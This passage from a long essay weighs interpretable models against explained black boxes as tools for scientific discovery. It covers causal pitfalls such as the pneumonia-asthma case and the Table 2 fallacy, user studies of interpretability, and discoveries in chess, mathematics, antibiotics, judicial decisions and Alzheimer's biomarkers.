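Geneformer's features matched known groups of genes far better than they matched the results of experiments on genes. As further evidence of this weakness, Posner and colleagues note that networks trained on data from single cells do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting what happens when someone alters a gene. Such predictions are causal, because one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Most training data come from observation rather than experiments, so readable models and black boxes have the same difficulty revealing causes.

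### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, on the same ranking measure as the Alzheimer's models. But another program, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

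The rule was true of the records because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who badly needed treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without asthma as an input, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also got more aggressive care, a network could treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. They therefore chose logistic regression. Its weight on asthma also had the wrong sign, but they could see the weight and change it.

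Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model had a curve for each of 46 inputs and terms for ten pairs. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

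The additive model made these patterns easy to see but contained no information about why they occurred. Intensive care was not one of the 46 inputs, so the explanation had to come from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret readable models causally.

The intensive-care explanation is itself a causal claim, and it may be incomplete. Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017) describes a similar pattern in people admitted to US hospitals in 2012 with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. After statistical adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower for the 23,386 patients with asthma than for the 203,603 without it. Better care could explain this, but so could asthma itself or the drugs used to treat it. The word "protects" in Healio's headline goes further than the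 data. Cleveland Clinic's account of the same study, *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, is worded more carefully.

### A correct prediction that gets the cause wrong

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to every pneumonia patient with asthma and usual care to everyone else, and that the two groups are otherwise alike:

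| | Patients | Care they received | Deaths | Deaths if all had received usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | Intensive | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| No asthma | 9,000 | Usual | 900 (10%) | 900 (10%) |

The last column is not in anyone's records. A transparent model trained on the records would predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the others, and a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would show the same figures. Both would match the recorded deaths but be wrong about the effect of asthma, which doubles a pneumonia patient's risk of death under the same care. Adding records from a million more patients at this hospital wouldn't correct the mistake.

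Adding care to the inputs wouldn't correct it either. Let $A$ be 1 for patients with asthma and $C$ be 1 for patients in intensive care. Then these formulas for the percentage who die all fit the records perfectly:

$$10 - 5A \qquad\qquad 10 - 5C \qquad\qquad 10 + 10A - 15C$$

Only the last is true. The records can't show this because $A$ equals $C$ for every patient. If the hospital had chosen 100 of the patients with asthma at random and given them usual care, the result would probably have identified the right formula, because the three formulas predict 5, 10 and 20 deaths. But Caruana and colleagues point out that experiments like this are usually unethical in medicine.

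Being able to edit the model is of limited help. If doctors deleted the asthma term, the model would predict a risk of about 10% for these patients, which is half their 20% risk under usual care. They could raise the term instead, but they would have to get the 20% figure from another source.

### Reading every coefficient as an effect

In one sense, the drop from 10% to 5% is a real effect. As long as the hospital keeps its policy, asthma leads to intensive care, which more than offsets the harm asthma does. The total effect of asthma, through every route, is therefore to lower the risk by 5 points, while its direct effect, with care held fixed, is to raise the risk by 10 points. A regression coefficient may represent either kind of effect, or neither.

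Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of reading all the coefficients in the same way. Table 1 of a medical paper usually describes the patients, and Table 2 often lists the coefficients of a regression. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke:

$$\text{log odds of stroke} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age}$$

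They assume that age affects smoking, that age and smoking both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. The regression has to include smoking and age, because otherwise it would attribute strokes caused by smoking and age to HIV. With both included, $\beta_1$ is the total effect of HIV. But $\beta_2$ is only a direct effect of smoking, because it leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely.

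To see the difference in numbers, suppose that smoking directly raises the risk of stroke by 3 percentage points. It also raises the chance of HIV infection by 10 points, and HIV raises the risk of stroke by 5 points. The total effect of smoking is then

$$3 + 0.10 \times 5 = 3.5$$

A regression that includes HIV would report only the 3.

Unmeasured causes make the coefficients even harder to interpret. Suppose stress makes people more likely to smoke and also causes strokes, but nobody measured it. The estimate for HIV is still right, because stress is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the regression includes. But the coefficient for smoking is wrong, because it includes some of the harm done by stress.

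The coefficient for age is also wrong, because comparing people of different ages who smoke equally means comparing people with different levels of stress. If people smoke either because they are older or because they are stressed, young smokers are more likely to be stressed than old ones. Smoking is a collider here, meaning a variable with two separate causes, and adjusting for it can create an association between those causes that did not exist before.

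*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a guide on the causal-diagram website DAGitty, concludes that people can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a regression as a total effect. To estimate several effects, they need several regressions, each with its own set of other inputs. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) gives a test for when a coefficient in a linear model equals the part of an effect that doesn't pass through the other inputs. Scientists can apply the test only if they already have a diagram of what causes what.

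People can easily make this mistake with transparent models because each input has a visible weight. For example, if one of the seven proteins in the Alzheimer's formula affects another, the first protein's weight leaves out the influence it has through the second, and the formula doesn't show this. A black box has no such weights, but people can misread a table of SHAP values in much the same way.

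The mistake is still common. In *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) cite a review that found it prevalent in oral health research. They recommend writing that a factor "was associated with" an outcome and avoiding words like "protective". They don't want researchers to stop publishing such tables, which gave useful early signals about who was at risk from COVID-19.

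### When a black box's curve shows a causal effect

Under certain conditions, an explanation of a black box does estimate a causal effect. For an input $X$, with the other inputs $C$ kept at their recorded values, the partial dependence curve is the average prediction:

$$\text{PD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_C\big[\hat m(x, C)\big]$$

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this has the same form as a formula by the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the effect of an intervention:

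$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \mathbb{E}_C\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, C]\big]$$

The left side is the average outcome if someone set $X$ to $x$ for everyone. If the black box $\hat m$ is a good approximation to the average outcome for each combination of inputs, the two formulas give the same answer, provided that $C$ satisfies the back-door condition. This has two parts:

- None of the other inputs is an effect of $X$, even an indirect one.
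- The other inputs block every "back-door path", meaning every chain of causal links between $X$ and the outcome that begins with a cause of $X$. In practice, they have to account for all the common causes of $X$ and the outcome, without creating new associations in the way that adjusting for smoking did.

For example, suppose doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients:

| | Patients | Number given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
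|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 500 | 100 | 5% | 10% |
| Severe illness | 500 | 400 | 30% | 40% |

In all, 125 of the 500 treated patients die (25%), compared with 80 of the 500 untreated patients (16%), so the drug looks harmful. The partial dependence curve averages the model's predictions for all 1,000 patients, first as if everyone had taken the drug and then as if no one had. Half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, so the average predicted risk is 17.5% with the drug and 25% without. If severity is the only common cause of treatment and death, the drug lowers the risk of death by 7.5 percentage points.

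The conditional curve that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend would show 25% and 16%. Those figures correctly describe how the two variables are associated, which was the researchers' question, but they would mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

Zhao and Hastie try their method on housing data from 506 areas around Boston, to see how air pollution affects prices. They assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other inputs, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that these inputs cover all the common causes of pollution and prices. The curves from three black boxes suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, at which point prices drop. The original study of these data had assumed a smooth relationship. Zhao and Hastie don't claim that pollution causes the drop, since an unmeasured difference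 between areas could also produce it.

Black boxes that predict well can still produce different curves. Zhao and Hastie used data on 398 car models to estimate how acceleration affects fuel economy. The estimated effect was small for every black box, but its direction differed among them.

The result applies to readable models too. In an additive model without interactions, the partial dependence curve for an input is the model's own curve for that input, shifted up or down. Reading that curve causally therefore requires meeting the same back-door condition. The pneumonia model probably fails it for asthma, because asthma causes wheezing, which is one of the other inputs. If the inputs left out wheezing and other effects of asthma, the curve could at best show asthma's total effect, which includes the benefit of intensive care.

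### Adding causal knowledge to explanations and models

Some newer explanation methods account for causal relations among the inputs. *Causal SHAP* (2025) first tries to infer these relations from the data. It uses an established algorithm called PC, which links every pair of variables and then removes a link if the two variables become unrelated once it holds others fixed. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of the effects. PC can't always determine the direction of a link, because "A causes B, which causes C" and "C causes B, which causes A" imply the same pattern of associations. Standard PC also assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables.

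*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) has a small example that shows what such methods change. To give its variables a meaning, suppose that exposure to a germ causes infection and infection causes fever. A model predicts infection by giving equal weight to exposure and fever. For a patient with both, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between them:

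| | Credit for exposure | Credit for fever |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, filling in from the correlations | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Causal SHAP | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Learning that a patient has a fever makes it more likely that the patient was exposed, so ordinary SHAP gives fever some credit for this. Causal SHAP calculates what the model would predict if someone gave the patient a fever. Causing a fever would not change whether the patient had been exposed, so fever gets less credit.

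But fever still gets 0.125, even though it does not cause infection. This correctly explains the model, which uses fever, but a doctor who took it as an account of infection would be wrong, despite the method's name. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* also looks for causes of a model's predictions. It replaces single pixels with larger features that people recognise, and allows for unmeasured common causes of those features and the predictions.

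Researchers can also build causal structure into the model. A model of the invented hospital could have one part that predicts a patient's care from whether they have asthma, and another that predicts death from asthma and care. Researchers could then change the care policy in the first part and recompute the predicted deaths. But the second part would still need data on asthma patients who received usual care, and this hospital has none. Researchers would also have to assume which variables affect which.

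Such a diagram is harder to draw when the data are images or other raw measurements. Posner and colleagues point out that standard methods for discovering causes start from a fixed list of variables, but working out what the variables are is often a large part of the scientific problem.

### What transparency and flexibility contribute

Transparent models make odd patterns easier to notice, but that advantage was probably greater in the 1990s, before partial dependence plots appeared in 2001. A plot for asthma would probably have shown the same suspicious drop in a neural network's predictions. But someone would have had to think to check each input, and the network could have contained complicated interactions that single-input plots average out.

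People also tend to look for explanations only when a result surprises them. Caruana and colleagues found that cancer raised the risk of dying from pneumonia, as one would expect. If differences in treatment had exaggerated this effect, the curve would still have looked sensible, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

Flexible models help with a different problem, where a formula of the wrong shape makes a harmless treatment look harmful. Suppose patients are split equally among ages 60, 70 and 80, and their risks of death are 10%, 10% and 40%. Half of the 80-year-olds, and no one else, take a drug that does nothing. A regression that represents age by a straight line attributes part of the rise at 80 to the drug and gives it a coefficient of 8.6 percentage points. Rudin suspected the same kind of error in ProPublica's model of COMPAS. A flexible model can compare treated and untreated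 80-year-olds and find no difference.

An additive model with a curve for age would also get this right, so the flexible model doesn't have to be a black box. Westreich and Greenland suspect that the wish for a simple table discourages researchers from using such curves. Black boxes have a clearer advantage when the common causes interact in complicated ways. Neither kind of model can adjust for a common cause that nobody recorded.

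Zhao and Hastie advise scientists to treat a promising curve as a hypothesis and test it with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. A readable curve may also show where to find a natural experiment. *Hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions* reports on a 2025 paper by Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, who used interpretable models to find where doctors' use of round-number thresholds affected patients' risk. Suppose doctors start a treatment when a blood test reaches 100, and the risk of death drops sharply at that point. Patients with readings of 99 and 101 are probably otherwise similar, so the size of the drop is a reasonable estimate of how much the treatment helps them. Researchers would still have to check that nothing else changes at 100, such as which ward the patients go to.

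## Whether people reason better with a transparent model

The case for interpretable models assumes that if a model's parts are small enough to understand, people can work out what it will predict, notice when it is wrong and combine it with what they already know. Wetzel and colleagues, for example, expect physicists to trace wrong predictions to particular features or steps and to form new hypotheses. The people who spotted the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records did something like this. But one success doesn't show how often people manage it, so researchers have tested the assumption in experiments.

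### How many parts a person can handle

The assumption draws on the fact that people can hold only a few items in mind at once. Psychologists have good evidence for a limit, though many now put it closer to four items than to the seven that Rudin mentions. But the limit doesn't directly set a maximum size for a model. An item can be a whole learned pattern, so an expert can take in more than a beginner. People can also look back at a printed formula instead of memorising it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) adds that a concept one person knows well may be unfamiliar to another, so no model has parts of the right size for everybody.

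Experiments support the more modest claim that smaller models are easier to follow. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which 25 people formed a better idea of how an AI system behaves when it had no irrelevant inputs, drew simpler boundaries between categories and made errors that were less random. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) cites another experiment, in which longer explanations overloaded readers.

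### Pricing apartments with a clear model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one part of New York with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model had either two inputs or eight. The team chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

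In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with those who saw no weights.

Being able to follow the two-input model didn't lead people to make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, they departed from its predictions about as much as people with the eight-input black box did, although both groups would have done better on average by copying their model's predictions.

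The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they were likely to be worth to someone buying a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the team divided all the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States.

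Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

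A misunderstanding may also have helped the people with a black box. Many seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower prediction than it actually made. They may then have kept their own estimates close to that guess. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction.

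These results apply more to people using a model to judge single cases than to scientists trying to learn from one. The participants were laypeople who earned between $1 and $2.50. A scientist knows the subject, usually checks for outliers and may study one model for months. The team also never asked participants what makes an apartment expensive, which is closer to what a scientist would want to know.

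A small pilot came closest to testing this. After a few examples, people who had seen the model's two weights began to give estimates close to its prediction before seeing that prediction. They had apparently learned the weights and started using them to price apartments. People are supposed to learn about a subject from a readable model in this way, but these people would presumably also have learned the model's error of overvaluing bathrooms.

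The researchers benefited from the transparency that distracted their participants. They invented the three-bathroom apartment after reading the weights and seeing that the model would overprice it, and they note that a black box would have been harder to examine this way. Transparency may therefore be more useful to people looking for a model's faults than to people busy with something else.

### Data scientists with curves and SHAP plots

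Data scientists examine models for a living, so they are a better stand-in for scientists. Kaur and colleagues watched 11 of them explore census data from 1994 with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model with its curves, and five used boosted trees with SHAP plots. The two models were almost equally accurate.

The team had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant using the additive model wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the team had prepared.

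The team then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same models. Those with the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly, such as which input was the third most important, and reported less mental effort. Some participants saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. This made people less confident in the model, and users of the additive model became more sceptical than users of SHAP. But few people in any group wrote down a suspicion, and most still considered the model ready to use.

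This direct comparison favours the readable model, but it mostly tested whether people could read a chart, which is only the first step in reasoning about the data.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked harder questions, such as why a model had misclassified someone or which change would reverse a prediction. They divided 119 machine-learning practitioners into five groups. One group had a black box and ordinary programming tools, and had to produce any explanation for themselves. The others had ready-made explanations:

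| What participants had | Average time on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 20 minutes | 59% |
| Additive model with charts | 4 minutes | 44% |
| Black box with SHAP charts | 5 minutes | 42% |
| Additive model with an interactive tool | 3 minutes | 41% |
| Black box with SHAP and an interactive tool | 5 minutes | 42% |

Two of the five answers to each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. People given either kind of explanation scored barely higher. The additive model's advantage in the earlier survey had almost disappeared.

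The team thinks people stop thinking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a ready-made chart gives them one quickly. The times in the table fit that explanation. But the test somewhat disadvantaged the groups with charts, because the answer that looked most obvious from the charts was always wrong. The group without charts also used about twice as many of the optional hints as the groups with static charts. The experiment is stronger evidence that people use explanations carelessly than that explanations make careful people reason worse.

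Experience seems to help. In the survey of 197 data scientists, those who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model to use. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices, while the experts cared more about efficiency and were more cautious.

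Unlike biologists or physicists, data scientists often have no special knowledge of the subject they are modelling. They can tell that a spike at age 38 is odd, but judging whether the curve for an unfamiliar protein is odd takes a biologist. Some studies deliberately use tasks that don't require such knowledge. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing an additive model's curves to match what people know, and tested it with seven data scientists on a loan model chosen for this reason. *NODE-GAM* (2021) mentions a study in which doctors found additive models interpretable, and another in which these models helped users discover more patterns than decision trees did. The most important claim for science is that experts reach better conclusions by combining a readable model with what they know. This has been tested much less than the claim that people can read the charts.

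### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

The best evidence that experts can learn from a black box comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, taught itself to play better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in the system that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

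They represented a concept as a list of weights, $v$, on the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered, and searched for weights that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity in the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ its activity in a weaker one. The search favours lists made up mostly of zeros, so that each concept depends on as little of the activity as possible.

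Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them in two ways. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves for a concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped any concept they could reconstruct as well from patterns in human games as from patterns in AlphaZero's own.

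Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters never saw any weights. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
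| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

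Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They describe no control group of players, such as one that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They did use random positions as a control with the earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned less from them than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept.

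The players improved, but no one could say exactly what they had learned. The team found it hard to state what the puzzles for a concept had in common. This may be a general difficulty with ideas that are new to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early layers of another strong chess network represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

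Chess is also an unusually favourable case for learning from a model. AlphaZero learned from the game itself, so there is little doubt that what it learned is about chess, and players can test it by playing. By contrast, doctors who learned equally well from the networks that detected COVID-19 would have learned to look at the markers on the x-rays.

### Feeling that one understands

People can feel that they understand something without being able to answer new questions about it. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, hope that scientists will "learn from the learners", but warn that explanations produced after training can give a false sense of understanding. The main experiments measured different things:

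| Study | What people reported | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Confidence in the model and in their own estimates | Guessing the model's predictions, estimating prices |
| Kaur and colleagues (2020) | Confidence that they understood the charts | Reading the charts, noticing planted faults |
| Kaur and colleagues (2024) | Confidence in their answers | Answering questions about the data and the model |
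| Schut and colleagues | Comments on the puzzles | Solving new puzzles without help |

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. The 11 data scientists who missed most of the planted faults rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In the survey that followed, people who felt more confident did read the charts more accurately, but fewer than 6% could correctly say what the scores on any of the charts meant. In the 2024 experiment, the group without ready-made explanations was less confident but gave more correct answers. In the first apartment experiment, people trusted the clear two-input model slightly more than the eight-input black box but followed it no more closely.

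A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 people feature-attribution-style explanations of a simulated AI's decisions and asked them to predict what it would decide. The researchers invented both the data and the AI so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They made the explanations 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Fewer people predicted well when the explanations were less correct, but even when the explanations were completely correct, only some participants did much better than chance.

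Most of these tests concern model understanding, because participants have to say what a model does or what a chart means. The grandmasters' final puzzles are closer to phenomenon understanding, since the players had to find good moves in new positions without AlphaZero's help. The puzzles also resemble de Regt's test of intelligibility, because a grandmaster who sees where a plan leads has recognised a consequence without calculating every line. A similar experiment in science could compare the two approaches by giving half of a group of biologists an additive model and the other half a black box with SHAP values for the same data. Researchers would then take both away and ask everyone to predict the results of laboratory experiments they had not seen.

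## What each approach has discovered

Actual discoveries are a rougher test of the two approaches than an experiment that randomly assigns scientists to one or the other. But they show whether anyone has used a model to learn something that held up afterwards. For each discovery, it helps to ask what the researchers found, what the model or its explanation contributed, how the finding was independently checked, and whether the other approach could have led to it.

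### Explanations that led to theorems

Mathematics has the strictest independent check, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where the idea came from. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes two theorems that began with explanations of neural networks.

One example comes from the study of knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians compare knots using invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop. Some invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature, and others come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Researchers suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds, so they trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric invariants.

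*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021), a critical review of the work, reports that Davies and colleagues used 2.7 million knots and about 12 geometric inputs, and that their network was right 78% of the time. They then measured how much the output changed when each input changed slightly. Three inputs stood out, and a second network given only those three did almost as well.

The three inputs were a number $\lambda$ and the two parts of a complex number $\mu = a + bi$. After thinking about their geometric meaning, the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

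$$\text{slope} = \text{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right) = \frac{\lambda a}{a^2 + b^2}$$

The signature is roughly half the slope. The team first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could never exceed a certain multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false, and the team managed to construct counterexamples. They then proved a revised version, in which $\sigma$ is the signature, $c$ is a constant and inj is another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius:

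$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| \le \frac{c \times \text{volume}}{\text{inj}^3}$$

Davis thinks the network contributed little here. It indicated which three inputs mattered, but people chose the original dozen, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The slope alone predicts the signature with 78% accuracy, so the network found nothing beyond it. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough with so few inputs and so many examples. An additive model could not have expressed the formula, because the effect of $a$ depends on $\lambda$ and $b$, but symbolic regression might well have found it.

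The other theorem, about ways of reordering a list, is a stronger case for explaining a black box. For certain pairs of reorderings, mathematicians can draw a graph (a set of points joined by lines) and calculate a short polynomial. About 40 years earlier, mathematicians had conjectured that the graph alone determines the polynomial. The graphs are hard to study by eye because some in the project had 362,880 points.

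Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph. They tried several ways of presenting the graph, and the network predicted much better from one smaller part of it, which earlier research had suggested. They then looked at which lines the network relied on. Lines that stood for swaps involving the first or last item in the list were unusually common among them, although the network's input didn't identify these lines. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into two simpler pieces, and they proved a formula that gives the polynomial from those pieces.

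The theorem covers one particular split of each graph. The team also conjectured that any split of this kind works, and confirmed this by computer for about three million graphs. A proof of the conjecture would settle the original problem. Davis accepts that conventional statistics would not have done as well here, because there are so many inputs and their relation to the polynomial is so complex. But the team had designed the network around what they already knew about such polynomials, rather than giving raw data to a general-purpose network.

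### Explanations that led to experiments

Outside mathematics, an explanation usually leads to an experiment. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong, Zheng and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds to see which stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and which harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to assess about 12 million other compounds.

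The same laboratory had already found the antibiotic halicin by testing the compounds with the best predictions, without an explanation. This time, the team searched each promising molecule for a smaller piece that was enough to give a high predicted activity. Molecules that share such a piece form a possible class of antibiotics, which is more useful to chemists than a single compound because they can make variations on it. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. One of the new classes worked against bacteria resistant to existing drugs, and it reduced infections in mice. As in Oh's diabetes example, this result doesn't depend on whether the explanations were faithful to the network.

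Whether a readable model would have worked is less clear. Chemists have long grouped drugs by shared structures, and they could give a simple model a list of these as inputs, but a list made in advance might not include the new one. *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* compares three explained models of activity against *S. aureus*: a random forest with SHAP values and two kinds of neural network. All three identified the key structures of known drugs, which suggests that no particular network is essential, although all three models are black boxes.

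*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) used a black box to study how American judges decide whom to jail before trial. By law, judges are supposed to base this decision on the risk the defendant poses. A neural network given only the defendant's mug shot accounted for a quarter to a half of the predictable variation in the decisions. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of being jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

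The network was predicting judges' behaviour, not defendants'. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied explained only 22.3% of the variation in its predictions. To find out what else it was using, the researchers:

1. altered mug shots by computer to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail while changing as little else as possible;
2. showed pairs of altered faces to people recruited online, who guessed which had the higher prediction and learned from feedback;
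3. asked these people to describe the difference in words;
4. had a separate group rate real mug shots for the feature that came up most often, and compared the ratings with the network's predictions.

The guesses were little better than chance at first but reached nearly 70% accuracy. Many people named the same feature, which the researchers call "well-groomed". The researchers then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and people named a second feature, "heavy-faced". Judges detained the most well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the least well-groomed quarter, and the most heavy-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced.

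The researchers did not interpret the altered faces themselves because they worried that, as with ink blots, they would see whatever they were inclined to see. They used several groups of strangers to check whether different people saw the same thing.

In a laboratory experiment, participants acting as judges saw criminal records with mug shots. A computer had randomly altered the faces to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants were more likely to jail defendants whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. This is evidence that appearance can affect such decisions, but the participants were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether either feature influences judges' actual decisions.

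Once people have rated the mug shots, an ordinary regression can show that grooming is associated with release. But a readable model could not have led the researchers to grooming, because nobody had recorded it as an input. Even staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not thought of these features. So the black box helped the researchers find out what to measure.

### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

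A project published in January 2026 by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting AI models, used a black box in much the same way. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

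Goodfire expected the model to rely mainly on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Simple probes could recover both methylation and the length of a DNA fragment from the model's internal activity, but this didn't show which of the two the model used. The team therefore used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity into features and calculated how much each one affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

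Fragment length has a plausible biological meaning. In a cell, DNA winds around protein spools that protect it from cuts, so many fragments are the length of the DNA around one spool, roughly 147 letters, or 167 with the connecting piece. Some of these lengths also stood out in the model's representations of fragments. Damage to a cell might change where the cuts fall, and cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection.

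The team then built a model that people can read. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave them

$$7 \times 354 = 2{,}478$$

possible inputs. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people, selected useful inputs each time, and kept the 11 that they had selected in at least 90% of the samples. These 11 inputs are ordinary measurements of blood, not the nine features from inside the network. A logistic regression on them needs no help from Pleiades.

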